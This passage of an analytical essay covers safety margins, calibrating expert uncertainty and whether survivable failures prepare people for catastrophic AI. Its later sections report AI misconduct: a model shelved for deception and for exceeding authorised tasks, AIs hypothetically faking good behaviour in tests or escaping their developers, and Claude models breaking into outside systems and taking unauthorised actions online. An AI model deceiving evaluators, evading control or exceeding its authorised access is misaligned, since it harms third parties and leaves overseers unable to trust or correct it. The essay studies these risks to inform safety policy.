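x ≈ 3 × (0.7u + 0.6),

which is 3.9 for u = 1 and 8.1 for u = 3. The full formula gives 3.8 and about 8. The last column below applies these values to an estimate of 100 with a stated standard deviation of 5.

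| u | Where it fits | Half-width of the 95% range, in stated standard deviations | 95% range for 100 ± 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correctly stated uncertainty | 1.96 | 90 to 110 |
| 1 | Physical and soil measurements | 3.8 | 81 to 119 |
| 3 | Population and energy projections | About 8 | 60 to 140 |

With u = 1, the formula also puts about 25% of errors beyond two standard deviations, within the observed 15% to 30%.

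An analyst using this method finds a record of similar estimates, works out its u, and widens the new range to match. Shlyakhter tried this on climate models. With a bell curve, there was a 1% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by more than 5°C, and setting u = 1 raised that threshold to 10°C. The narrower range scientists now give suggests that 10°C was too pessimistic, although Shlyakhter would presumably have widened that range too.

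### Later tests found even larger surprises

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, ran a much larger test, on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and other fields. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by their combined uncertainty. Large disagreements were common everywhere. Between laboratories measuring the same samples or standards, 12% of differences exceeded five standard deviations. Under a bell curve, a difference that large would occur about once in 1.7 million comparisons.

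Some causes of error were hard to foresee. At a large particle collider near Geneva, stray electric current from local trains disturbed the magnets for years before anyone noticed. A careful German team published a value for the strength of gravity that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and took eight years to find the faulty assumption behind it.

Bailey found that large errors were even more common than Shlyakhter's formula predicts. In that formula, the chance of an error falls exponentially as its size grows, so with u = 1 an error of 20 standard deviations is about 2,200 times rarer than one of 10. Bailey's data fit a power law better. In the nuclear data, doubling the size of an error makes it only about four times rarer. The two curves are fairly close at three or four standard deviations but differ greatly around 20, the range where catastrophic errors would fall.

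The exponential curve did better in a smaller test. López-Corredoira (2022), in *Hubble tensions*, studied 163 values published between 1976 and 2019 for the Hubble constant, which measures how fast the universe is expanding. The true value is still in dispute, so he compared each with the weighted average. The fitted chance of an error above x standard deviations was

P(x) = 0.93 × e^(−0.72x),

which gives a 95% range of about 4.1 standard deviations, very close to Shlyakhter's 3.8. But López-Corredoira had first left out a value more than 20 standard deviations from the average.

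Particle physicists already correct for this kind of overconfidence. When measurements of the same quantity disagree too much, the group that compiles them widens the uncertainty of their average by a scale factor, as *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors* (2020) explains. The factor is calculated from the measurements themselves, so nobody has to choose a similar field to borrow a margin from. But this works only when there are several measurements and they disagree. If every team makes the same mistake, their results may agree, and then the uncertainty isn't widened.

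### The surprises Shlyakhter left out

Shlyakhter also removed the largest errors, and many more of them. In most of his data, he dropped everything beyond ten standard deviations to exclude blunders such as typing mistakes. This is a sensible rule for studying ordinary overconfidence. He reports that 5% to 10% of routine scientific data are gross errors, and that moving the cut-off made little difference to the pattern in his physical measurements.

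But many of the errors he dropped from the projections were not typing mistakes. Shlyakhter's *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994) says he excluded 31 of 164 countries from the population data because of extreme errors, with causes such as unexpected migration and governments misreporting their populations for political reasons. A margin for unknown hazards is supposed to cover events that the forecasters' model did not include.

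If the widened range of eight standard deviations covers 95% of the 133 countries that Shlyakhter kept, it covers about 126. It misses all 31 that he dropped, so it covers only 77% of the full 164. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, he kept only 114 countries, which would lower the figure to about 66%. For the energy projections, he set the cut-off at 100 standard deviations and still dropped about a quarter of the cases.

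Bailey kept such errors in his analysis and counted them. Differences of more than ten standard deviations made up about 0.05% of comparisons for the most stable particles, 0.3% in medicine and 4.2% between laboratories. In the largest disagreement between laboratories, one reported a radioactivity of 139,352 for water whose true value was about 31, apparently by simple mistake. We can learn nothing about physics from such a mistake, but it would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the number to decide whether the water was safe.

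### Choosing a comparison class

Anyone who borrows a margin has to choose a comparison class, which is the set of past cases that supplies the rate of error. The choice can easily matter more than the mathematics. These are the half-widths of the 95% range that Bailey found in different fields:

| Comparison class | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Stable particles | 2.5 |
| Medical research | 3.5 |
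| All particle physics | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 9.0 |

The widest range is 3.6 times the narrowest. Choosing the most careful scientists as the model for an important calculation doesn't settle which range to use. Six leading national laboratories produced few extreme errors when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but many more when they did chemical analyses.

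The result also depends on which years are counted. López-Corredoira had to remove 27 of the 163 Hubble values, or 17%, before the rest agreed as well as their stated uncertainties implied. For values published from 2001 onwards, he had to remove only 6 of 85, or 7%. An astronomer could argue that the old record no longer applies because people now understand why the early uncertainties were too small. López-Corredoira replies that today's astronomers can't be sure they will still trust their error bars in 30 or 40 years.

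Rocket engineers have the same problem. Scientific American reported that John Honeycutt, who led the management team for NASA's Artemis II flight to the Moon, said in March 2026 that only one new rocket in two succeeds. He added that his own rocket was in a much better position. In data from Benjamin and colleagues, 5 of 19 first launches (26%) failed. Over each rocket's first five launches, the failure rate ranged from 60% for Soyuz and Atlas, through 20% for Delta, to zero for the Shuttle, which later lost two crews.

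The two methods also correct the same estimate by very different amounts. Suppose an engineer models a load with a bell curve and calculates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it exceeds a structure's strength. With NASA's typical M of 4, the chance becomes 1 in 200. With Shlyakhter's method, it becomes about 1 in 20 if the engineer is as overconfident as a physicist, and about 1 in 6 if as overconfident as the population forecasters. Shlyakhter's correction is so large because the probability of a rare event on a bell curve depends almost entirely on the stated standard deviation.

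### The losses behind a borrowed margin

A borrowed margin lets a new project benefit from failures that other projects had first. On the early Soyuz curve, a rocket fails about 36 times in its first 125 flights. Engineers could remove hidden faults because rockets kept failing, and Benjamin and colleagues could measure the effect because there were so many failures. In a shorter 2014 version of the paper, they say that the method examines programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses.

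The method therefore still relies on feedback from failures, which it takes from one system and applies to another. The ratio also leaves out faults that by chance never destroyed a rocket. The steady decline in risk is an average, and individual rockets need not follow it. In November 2026, for example, the American rocket Vulcan failed again on the flight that was supposed to return it to service, as Smith (2026) reports in *Vulcan’s Return-to-Flight Fails*.

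Shlyakhter's method also requires a record of errors, but they can be harmless errors that a better measurement or a new census exposes. People can therefore learn about overconfidence without waiting for a disaster.

But exposing an error does not make the next expert more careful. Shlyakhter followed successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives. The measurements moved closer to the accepted value, but their errors did not shrink relative to their stated uncertainties. Bailey likewise found that leaving out results from before 2000 did not reduce the large errors in most fields.

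### What would justify using these margins for AI

Someone might apply NASA's table to AI. Suppose a developer calculated a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new system would cause a catastrophe. If the developer was working under heavy time pressure, with new technology and at a scale beyond its experience, the table would suggest an M of 4 to 9, and so a total risk of 1 in 200 to 1 in 100.

The 1 in 1,000 estimate would be very hard to justify. Benjamin and colleagues require a full risk assessment that agrees with the record of comparable systems after long service. An AI developer would need a reasonably complete list of the ways its system could cause a catastrophe, and some record against which to check the probabilities. Without these, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, and multiplying it by 5 or 10 would give false reassurance.

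An expert's general estimate would not be an adequate substitute. Toby Ord's allowance for unforeseen risks implies an M of only about 0.25, well below NASA's value for even the calmest new project. But NASA's ratios come from calculations that left out unknown hazards, while Ord's figures are broad judgements that may already allow for his own ignorance. Applying an M of 4 to the risks he listed, which come to about 13% over the century, would give a total of 67%, but this difference means the calculation isn't a good reason to believe that total.

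A developer could justify the transfer better by testing it on failures that people survive. Before each release, it could publish its estimates of the chance that the system would cause particular kinds of harm, and later compare them with what happened. If the actual rates were about five times the predicted ones for many systems and several developers, a multiplier of 5 would have some support from evidence about AI itself. The developer should choose the multiplier before seeing the results, and check it on systems that weren't used to choose it.

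Even a good result would apply mainly to the kind of harm that had already occurred. If unlisted catastrophes have different causes from everyday failures, they need not be five times as likely as the listed ones, just as unexpected migration did not follow the pattern of ordinary population errors. The developer would need some reason to think the same weaknesses cause everyday failures and catastrophes, such as evidence that the design features and time pressure behind small failures also make large ones more likely. It would also have to keep the most extreme cases in the data, even if they looked like blunders.

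## Advanced AI and whether survivable failures can prepare for one that is not

A developer that had tested its multiplier on everyday AI failures would still have to assume that catastrophes have similar causes, and it could not check this by waiting for one. More generally, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people learned to manage dangerous animals, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, because each disaster left survivors who could change their habits and institutions. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do so, so people have to foresee such risks and pay to prevent them before any loss has shown that the spending is necessary. Bostrom also thought that people's fear of these risks was probably badly calibrated, because nobody has ever seen such a catastrophe.

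Bostrom's list of possible catastrophes includes a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more intelligent than people and whose makers gave it the wrong goal. It also includes "something unforeseen". People can't prepare specifically for a hazard they haven't foreseen, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs a safety margin.

People have sometimes judged an existential risk correctly without a failure to learn from. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could check this with calculations based on well-tested physics, and the fear was groundless. A critic writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, goes further, arguing that people can recover from any mistake made in the normal advance of science. If that is right, failure feedback could still work for AI. But past recoveries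 support this claim only for technologies people have already had.

### What earlier missions taught NASA

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for about two decades, applied the argument to AI in a 2026 essay on irreversible mistakes. A first critical try is the first attempt at something where failure would prevent any further attempt. For AI, that would be the first time people run systems powerful enough to kill everyone if something went badly wrong. Two of Yudkowsky's examples come from spaceflight.

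NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software in November 1982 to protect its battery. They had designed the lander to accept updates so that they could fix problems after launch. But this update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which the lander needed to receive further updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics almost exactly and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on the ground.

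Yudkowsky argues that NASA's engineers had learned from earlier missions but not enough, and he expects the same of AI developers. He writes that Mars Observer might have failed even sooner if the engineers had had less experience. He also rejects a view that critics often attribute to him, that people should perfect a theory of AI safety without learning from experiments.

He thinks AI will be harder than spaceflight, partly because researchers understand the inside of an AI model far less than NASA understood space. Safe tests of AI also differ from the dangerous situation because they are safe. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they would steal a billion, since a clever thief would return the ten dollars. Likewise, an AI that can't take over may behave well because it predicts that an attempt would fail.

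*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's earlier list of reasons for pessimism, claims that all of the difficulties could be solved with 100 years and unlimited retries. Most neural networks once used a complicated function called a sigmoid, which carries training signals poorly through many layers. A much simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero works far better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky fears that people will reach the first critical try before finding the simple methods that work.

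The two missions show that a spacecraft can have a fatal fault despite experience, tests and good physics. They don't show that failure is likely, because Yudkowsky chose missions that ended in mistakes. Viking 1 was the first American spacecraft to land on Mars, and it landed safely. Most of the new rockets that Benjamin and colleagues studied succeeded on their first launch, but about a quarter failed, which would be a terrible rate if a single failure could kill everyone.

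### Learning from weaker AI

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agrees that people have to get the first critical try right, but he expects them to learn a great deal before it, because researchers can build small models that fail in similar ways. Developers also train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so he thinks a safety method need not jump from weak systems to extremely powerful ones in one step. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because training it to do impressive things selects against systems that hold back.

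Sam Marks, who was then moving into the field from mathematics, made a similar point about deception. An AI may try to deceive people before it can do so well. Developers would then catch some clumsy attempts and could improve their methods.

Yudkowsky replies that gradual change helps only if people can correct their mistakes quickly enough. In 1940 German troops entered France one unit after another, but France had no time to rebuild its forts between arrivals. Similarly, if AI developers needed a year to fix a newly discovered flaw and released a more capable model every four months, they would have released three more models by the time they fixed it. Christiano doesn't expect a long warning either. He thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

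Christiano also concedes that developers may not be forced to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that keep it from turning against people, until it is too late. Engineers have to change their designs after a bridge collapses, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Christiano thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

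Marks is more hopeful about commercial pressure, because a company can't use an AI to run a power grid if the AI keeps doing dangerous things. That pressure should get rid of faults that customers notice, but it gives companies much less reason to fix a fault that would appear only once the AI had a real chance to seize control.

A serious accident that people survived could supply some of the missing pressure. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI should be ready to use such accidents to win one. They add that this might fail because countries and companies are in a race, and each has a strong incentive to continue. Covid, which Ord called a warning shot, didn't bring even the expected burst of spending.

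### Whether there has to be a critical try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one try isn't always worrying, because the danger depends on how likely failure is. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water has only one try at not being fatally poisoned, but poisoning is unlikely. People have sometimes made failure unlikely by practising in similar but safer conditions, as they did before the Moon landing.

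Carlsmith also asks whether AI has to reach a critical try at all. He looks for the first point at which AI could kill or disempower everyone if it tried, and distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| What could disempower humanity | Can people prevent AI from reaching this point? |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Plausibly, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough |
| Several AIs working together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to guard against others |
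| Several AIs seeking power separately within a short period | Harder still, because stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
| Several AIs seeking power separately over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have more time to respond |

If two AIs escape from their developers six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out. The first escape would then be a survivable failure that people could learn from. If both escape in the same week, people may lose control for good.

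Keeping power widely spread could therefore turn one fatal failure into several survivable ones, which seems a very good reason to do it. But a war or natural disaster might give many AIs a chance to seek power at once, just as one tsunami disabled most of the generators at Fukushima. Yudkowsky would add that people can try a plan to have AIs guard against one another only once. Carlsmith warns that people may not know when the first critical try is happening.

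### How much transfers

Yudkowsky and his critics agree that experiments teach people something and that some failures may be final. They disagree about how far lessons from AI that could not cause a catastrophe apply to AI that could. In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can safely train and test an AI only in situations where they could survive its misbehaviour, but they then have to rely on it to behave well in situations where they could not.

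More testing soon stops helping with this. Suppose an AI passes n safe tests without misbehaving. By the rule of three, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 3/n. Let t be the chance that a dangerous situation is similar enough for this result to apply, and r the chance of failure if it isn't. The risk in the dangerous situation is then at most about

t × 3/n + (1 − t) × r.

With 30,000 tests, a t of 90% and an r of 50%, the risk is 0.00009 + 0.05, or about 5%. Running ten times as many tests would lower it by less than 0.01 percentage points. Nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the tests don't transfer.

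Sometimes that chance is small. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the opportunity, even if the friend has never had one. But people have long experience of how friends behave and very little of powerful AI.

Carlsmith gives several reasons transfer may be harder for AI. Developers can't always tell whether complicated behaviour was good. They can't see clearly how an AI reaches its decisions or test how it would respond to technologies that don't exist yet. As AI becomes more capable, fewer tests are safe, because an AI that is extremely good at hacking or manipulation could be dangerous even in a laboratory.

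An AI that was deliberately trying to pass the tests would be even harder to judge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI would seize control if it could. If such an AI would recognise every test, it would pass them all, so even a million clean tests should leave the figure at 10%. If each test instead had an independent 10% chance of fooling such an AI into revealing itself, thirty clean tests would cut the figure to about 0.5%.

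Developers could gather evidence about transfer by studying similar changes that people can survive, as Carlsmith suggests. A developer that published predictions to test its multiplier could also publish them before making a model much more capable or giving it much more access. Repeated failures that nobody had predicted would support Yudkowsky, while predictions that kept holding, even when a model believed it had a real chance to escape, would support Christiano.

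There won't be many such steps, though. After ten without a surprise, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a surprise at each step is still 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). None of the ten would have been the step to an AI that could take over, and that step may be unlike the others.

Better ways of reading an AI's internal workings could help more, because they might reveal a dangerous goal before the AI acts on it. Researchers could test these methods by secretly training a harmless but unwanted goal into a model and seeing whether another team finds it. AI researchers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can put an AI through huge numbers of controlled situations and see how each change in its training affects its behavior.

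Without such evidence, neither side has established how much transfers. Yudkowsky's space probe example shows that transfer can fail, but it can't be used to estimate t. Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them. An AI developer shouldn't treat t as close to 1 just because its current models behave well.

### Trial and error with dangerous technology

People had a similar dispute about chemicals and nuclear power. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they know it is safe. He argued that people can't meet this demand because they learn what is safe largely by trying things. He also argued that it does harm, because existing hazards keep hurting people while regulators hold back technologies that might reduce them. In an earlier book,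 *Risk and Culture*, Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas warned that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who are less used to it.

Banning every AI system that lacks a proof of safety could delay new medicines and would stop the experiments on weaker AI from which Christiano hopes to learn. Wildavsky therefore offers a good argument for allowing survivable failures. But in his account, people benefit from an error by doing better on the next trial, which is impossible after a fatal error.

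If there are critical tries, humanity has to survive all of them, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues consider humanity's survival over a few thousand years and argue that safety measures would have to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful. If the measures had a 1% chance of failing fatally each year, humanity would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a 99% chance of lasting that long, the annual risk would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

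Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse described a middle course in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986). They studied how Americans had so far dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering and threats to the atmosphere without a catastrophe. In the more successful cases, regulators began with strict precautions, then relaxed or tightened them as tests and experience made the risk clearer.

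Genetic engineering is probably the clearest example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments because nobody knew whether altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned the most worrying experiments and required others to use secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. Researchers then tested the danger by putting the genes of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected, and by the end of the 1970s the NIH was loosening the rules. Because regulators had started with a large safety margin, they could use tests rather than disasters to correct it.

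An AI developer could begin in the same way by isolating a new model, limiting who can use it and loosening each restriction as evidence accumulates. But the bacteria stayed much the same while scientists learned about them, whereas developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Evidence that one model's restrictions were excessive is a much stronger reason to relax them for that model than for its successor. An AI might also pretend to be harmless during testing, which the bacteria couldn't do.

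The strategy works only if the first precautions can contain the worst failure. A secure laboratory can hold most bacteria, but nobody knows how to contain an AI that is much better than people at hacking and persuasion. Morone and Woodhouse's approach therefore fits AI best while systems are still weak enough to contain. A developer following it would have to stop making its models more capable once it could no longer show that its precautions would contain them. Competition makes stopping harder for AI companies than it was for biologists, many of whom depended on the government agency that wrote the rules.

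### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors' records understate the risk of disasters that could have killed all observers, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to read the record. By this argument, a long record without catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Across 1,000 planets with such a volcano, we would expect 500 eruptions. People would survive on 50 of those planets and on the 500 without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9%, would have had an eruption. A survivor who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor is larger for deadlier eruptions.

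In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom use the ages of planets to judge how often cosmic catastrophes destroy them, because this evidence depends less on Earth's own survival. If such catastrophes were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, so they are probably rare.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors don't need a special correction. Their records do contain too few eruptions for any given risk, but their survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and the two effects cancel. To see why, let P be the chance of an eruption in each period and Q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n periods, all of which people survive, is

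P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k.

The last factor is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect the estimate. The rest is the formula for tossing a biased coin, so the best estimate of P is k/n. If survivors find one eruption in 11 periods, their history is about 72 times as likely if the true rate is 1 in 11 as if it is 1 in 2. If the rate were 1 in 2, survivors would often have a record like this, but people would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of surviving all 11 periods.

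Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and faces no danger from the volcano. The Martian could have seen Earth's people die out, while the people on Earth could not. But both have the same record of eruptions and should reach the same estimate.

Surviving does seem to be evidence that the risk is lower. In an online discussion opened by Rose (2024), a commenter named Trammell supposes that the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After people survive one year, the chance that the higher figure is correct falls from 50% to 36%, as it would for any other event that didn't happen. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, finds that a small anthropic shadow, in which survival hides some of the risk from survivors, can remain under some assumptions about which observers people should count themselves among, but he considers those assumptions unreasonable.

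The rest of the claim is mostly ordinary statistics. By the rule of three, about 80 years with nuclear weapons and no extinction are still compatible with an extinction risk of almost 4% a year. Records are also misleading when they include only cases picked afterwards because they survived. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. Judging insurers' reserves only by the companies still in business would be the same mistake.

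For AI, the lack of trials is a much bigger problem than the lack of observers. Humanity's long survival is evidence about asteroids and volcanoes because those hazards were present all along. People have no comparable record of living with AI that could kill everyone, so their survival so far can't show how dangerous such AI would be.

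## AI developers and what incidents and tests reveal about their margins

AI developers have no record of AI powerful enough to kill everyone, but they have a growing record of AI that broke rules or caused harm. As a kind of safety margin, they try to stop short of capabilities they consider dangerous, postpone training or releases, and monitor what their models do. An incident, a test or an outside review could show that one of these margins is too small.

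### A sixfold buffer of computing power

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set an unusually explicit margin in September 2023. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to train models past certain dangerous capabilities until it had stronger safeguards. It planned to use tests to detect when a model was getting close. But the tests took time, so a model might pass the dangerous level between one test and the next.

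Under the policy, Anthropic would measure progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally good model with no improvement in methods, and test after every fourfold increase. It aimed to design tests that gave a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model just misses the warning level at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next. The dangerous level is then still 1.5 times (6/4) higher, which leaves some room to continue training while the tests run.

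Anthropic chose six because it was larger than four. The policy gave no data on how accurately the tests located the dangerous level. If a test triggered only at twice the intended level, a model could reach eight times the intended level before the next test, well past the dangerous level at six. Any error of more than 50% in that direction would use up the buffer. The buffer also covered only the capabilities on Anthropic's list, so it gave no protection against a dangerous capability that nobody had thought to test for.

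Boiler engineers had decades of service records when they lowered their safety factor, but Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer after 13 months. The October 2024 version of its policy relied instead on informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before its next full tests. A third version went further. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" if Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic now publishes long reports arguing that the risk from its current models is low.

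### A shelved model and a six-week delay

Developers still hold models back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

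OpenAI acted on a test instead of waiting for an accident. But to know whether it set the right threshold, it would need to know how often models on each side of it go on to do serious harm. If it shelves every model that fails, it never sees how dangerous those models would have been. Models that pass do provide a record, but so far only of harms that people can survive. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. OpenAI must therefore rely heavily on judgement to set its threshold, although that judgement may be good.

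In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to an announcement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

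Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This explains how much the delay sets Anthropic back against competitors, but not how much it improves safety. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks uses up about half its lead, whether the security work takes two weeks or two years. Amodei refers to a higher standard of alignment and security, which could in principle be used to decide when training starts, but he doesn't define it in the passage. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

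According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic increased this margin without a failure, which gives some hope that people can act in advance. But incidents had already had some effect. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards, after a wave of incidents that summer.

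In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. For that promise to work as a safety margin, the company would have to decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to stop.

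### Why incident counts do not give a failure rate

The number of recorded harmful AI incidents rose by about 55% a year from 2023 to 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

Turning these counts into a failure rate requires dividing them by the amount of AI use. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025, incidents per unit of use fell by 22%. The share of incidents that people report can also change. If people reported 10% of incidents one year and 15% the next, the count would rise by half even if the actual number of incidents stayed the same.

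Williams and Scurrell consider the counts severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet. Many failures probably go unnoticed too. Fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they use.

The total also combines very different events. In one of Williams and Scurrell's examples, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. In another, criminals used fake video of an employee's colleagues to obtain $25 million. The first was a product failure and the second was fraud with a new tool, and neither is much evidence about whether an AI would escape its developer's control.

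Reactor analysts can compare very different near misses because they have a list of accident paths. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded that such a list is much harder to make for AI, because general-purpose systems in open-ended settings can fail in ways nobody can specify in advance. One adapted method gives broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk models, but experts don't agree on what those are.

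The many uses that go well may encourage people to trust AI too much. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls the gap between how much people rely on AI and how much they should "calibration debt", and suggests that severe failures may be too rare to close it. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the pattern resembles what happened to insurers during Florida's decades with few hurricanes.

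### What developers have to report in California and New York

Two state laws could improve the record.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| What developers must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Critical safety incidents, under a definition close to California's |
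| Near misses | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded |

Under the California law, the first three kinds of incident all involve actual harm. They are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

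Only the fourth kind can be a near miss. A developer has to report that its model deceived it to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act, from 2025, covered more near misses. For example, it included a model acting without a user's request if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law is much closer to California's. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

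New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but the definition of an incident matters more for learning. American reactor owners must report every failure of a safety function, even if nobody is hurt, so analysts had thousands of reports to study. But an AI developer could have many frightening near misses without having to report any of them to either state.

### Four break-ins during hacking tests

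On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems three times during tests of their hacking ability. According to Claude's instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the outside partner's test environment had connected it to the open internet. As is usual for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

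Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the break-ins. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, from tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It used AI agents to search them because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January.

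Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search turned up the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

The first search found one break-in per 47,000 transcripts, while the second found one per 120 million, a rate about 2,600 times lower. To calculate how often Claude breaks into real systems when it has the chance, Anthropic would instead have to count only the tests in which Claude had both a reason to attack something and an accidental route to the internet. The second search is good evidence that there were few other break-ins of this kind. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour that left no sign of internet access, or that Claude failed to recognise as serious.

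In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into a convenient conclusion, and the other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in system cards, its published reports on each model's tests. As with the Shuttle's foam, people knew about the hazard before it did serious damage.

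Which safety margin people increase depends on what they think caused the failure. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. On that view, the remedy is to check the network settings, and the company can trust the model as much as before. But on 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain those actions.

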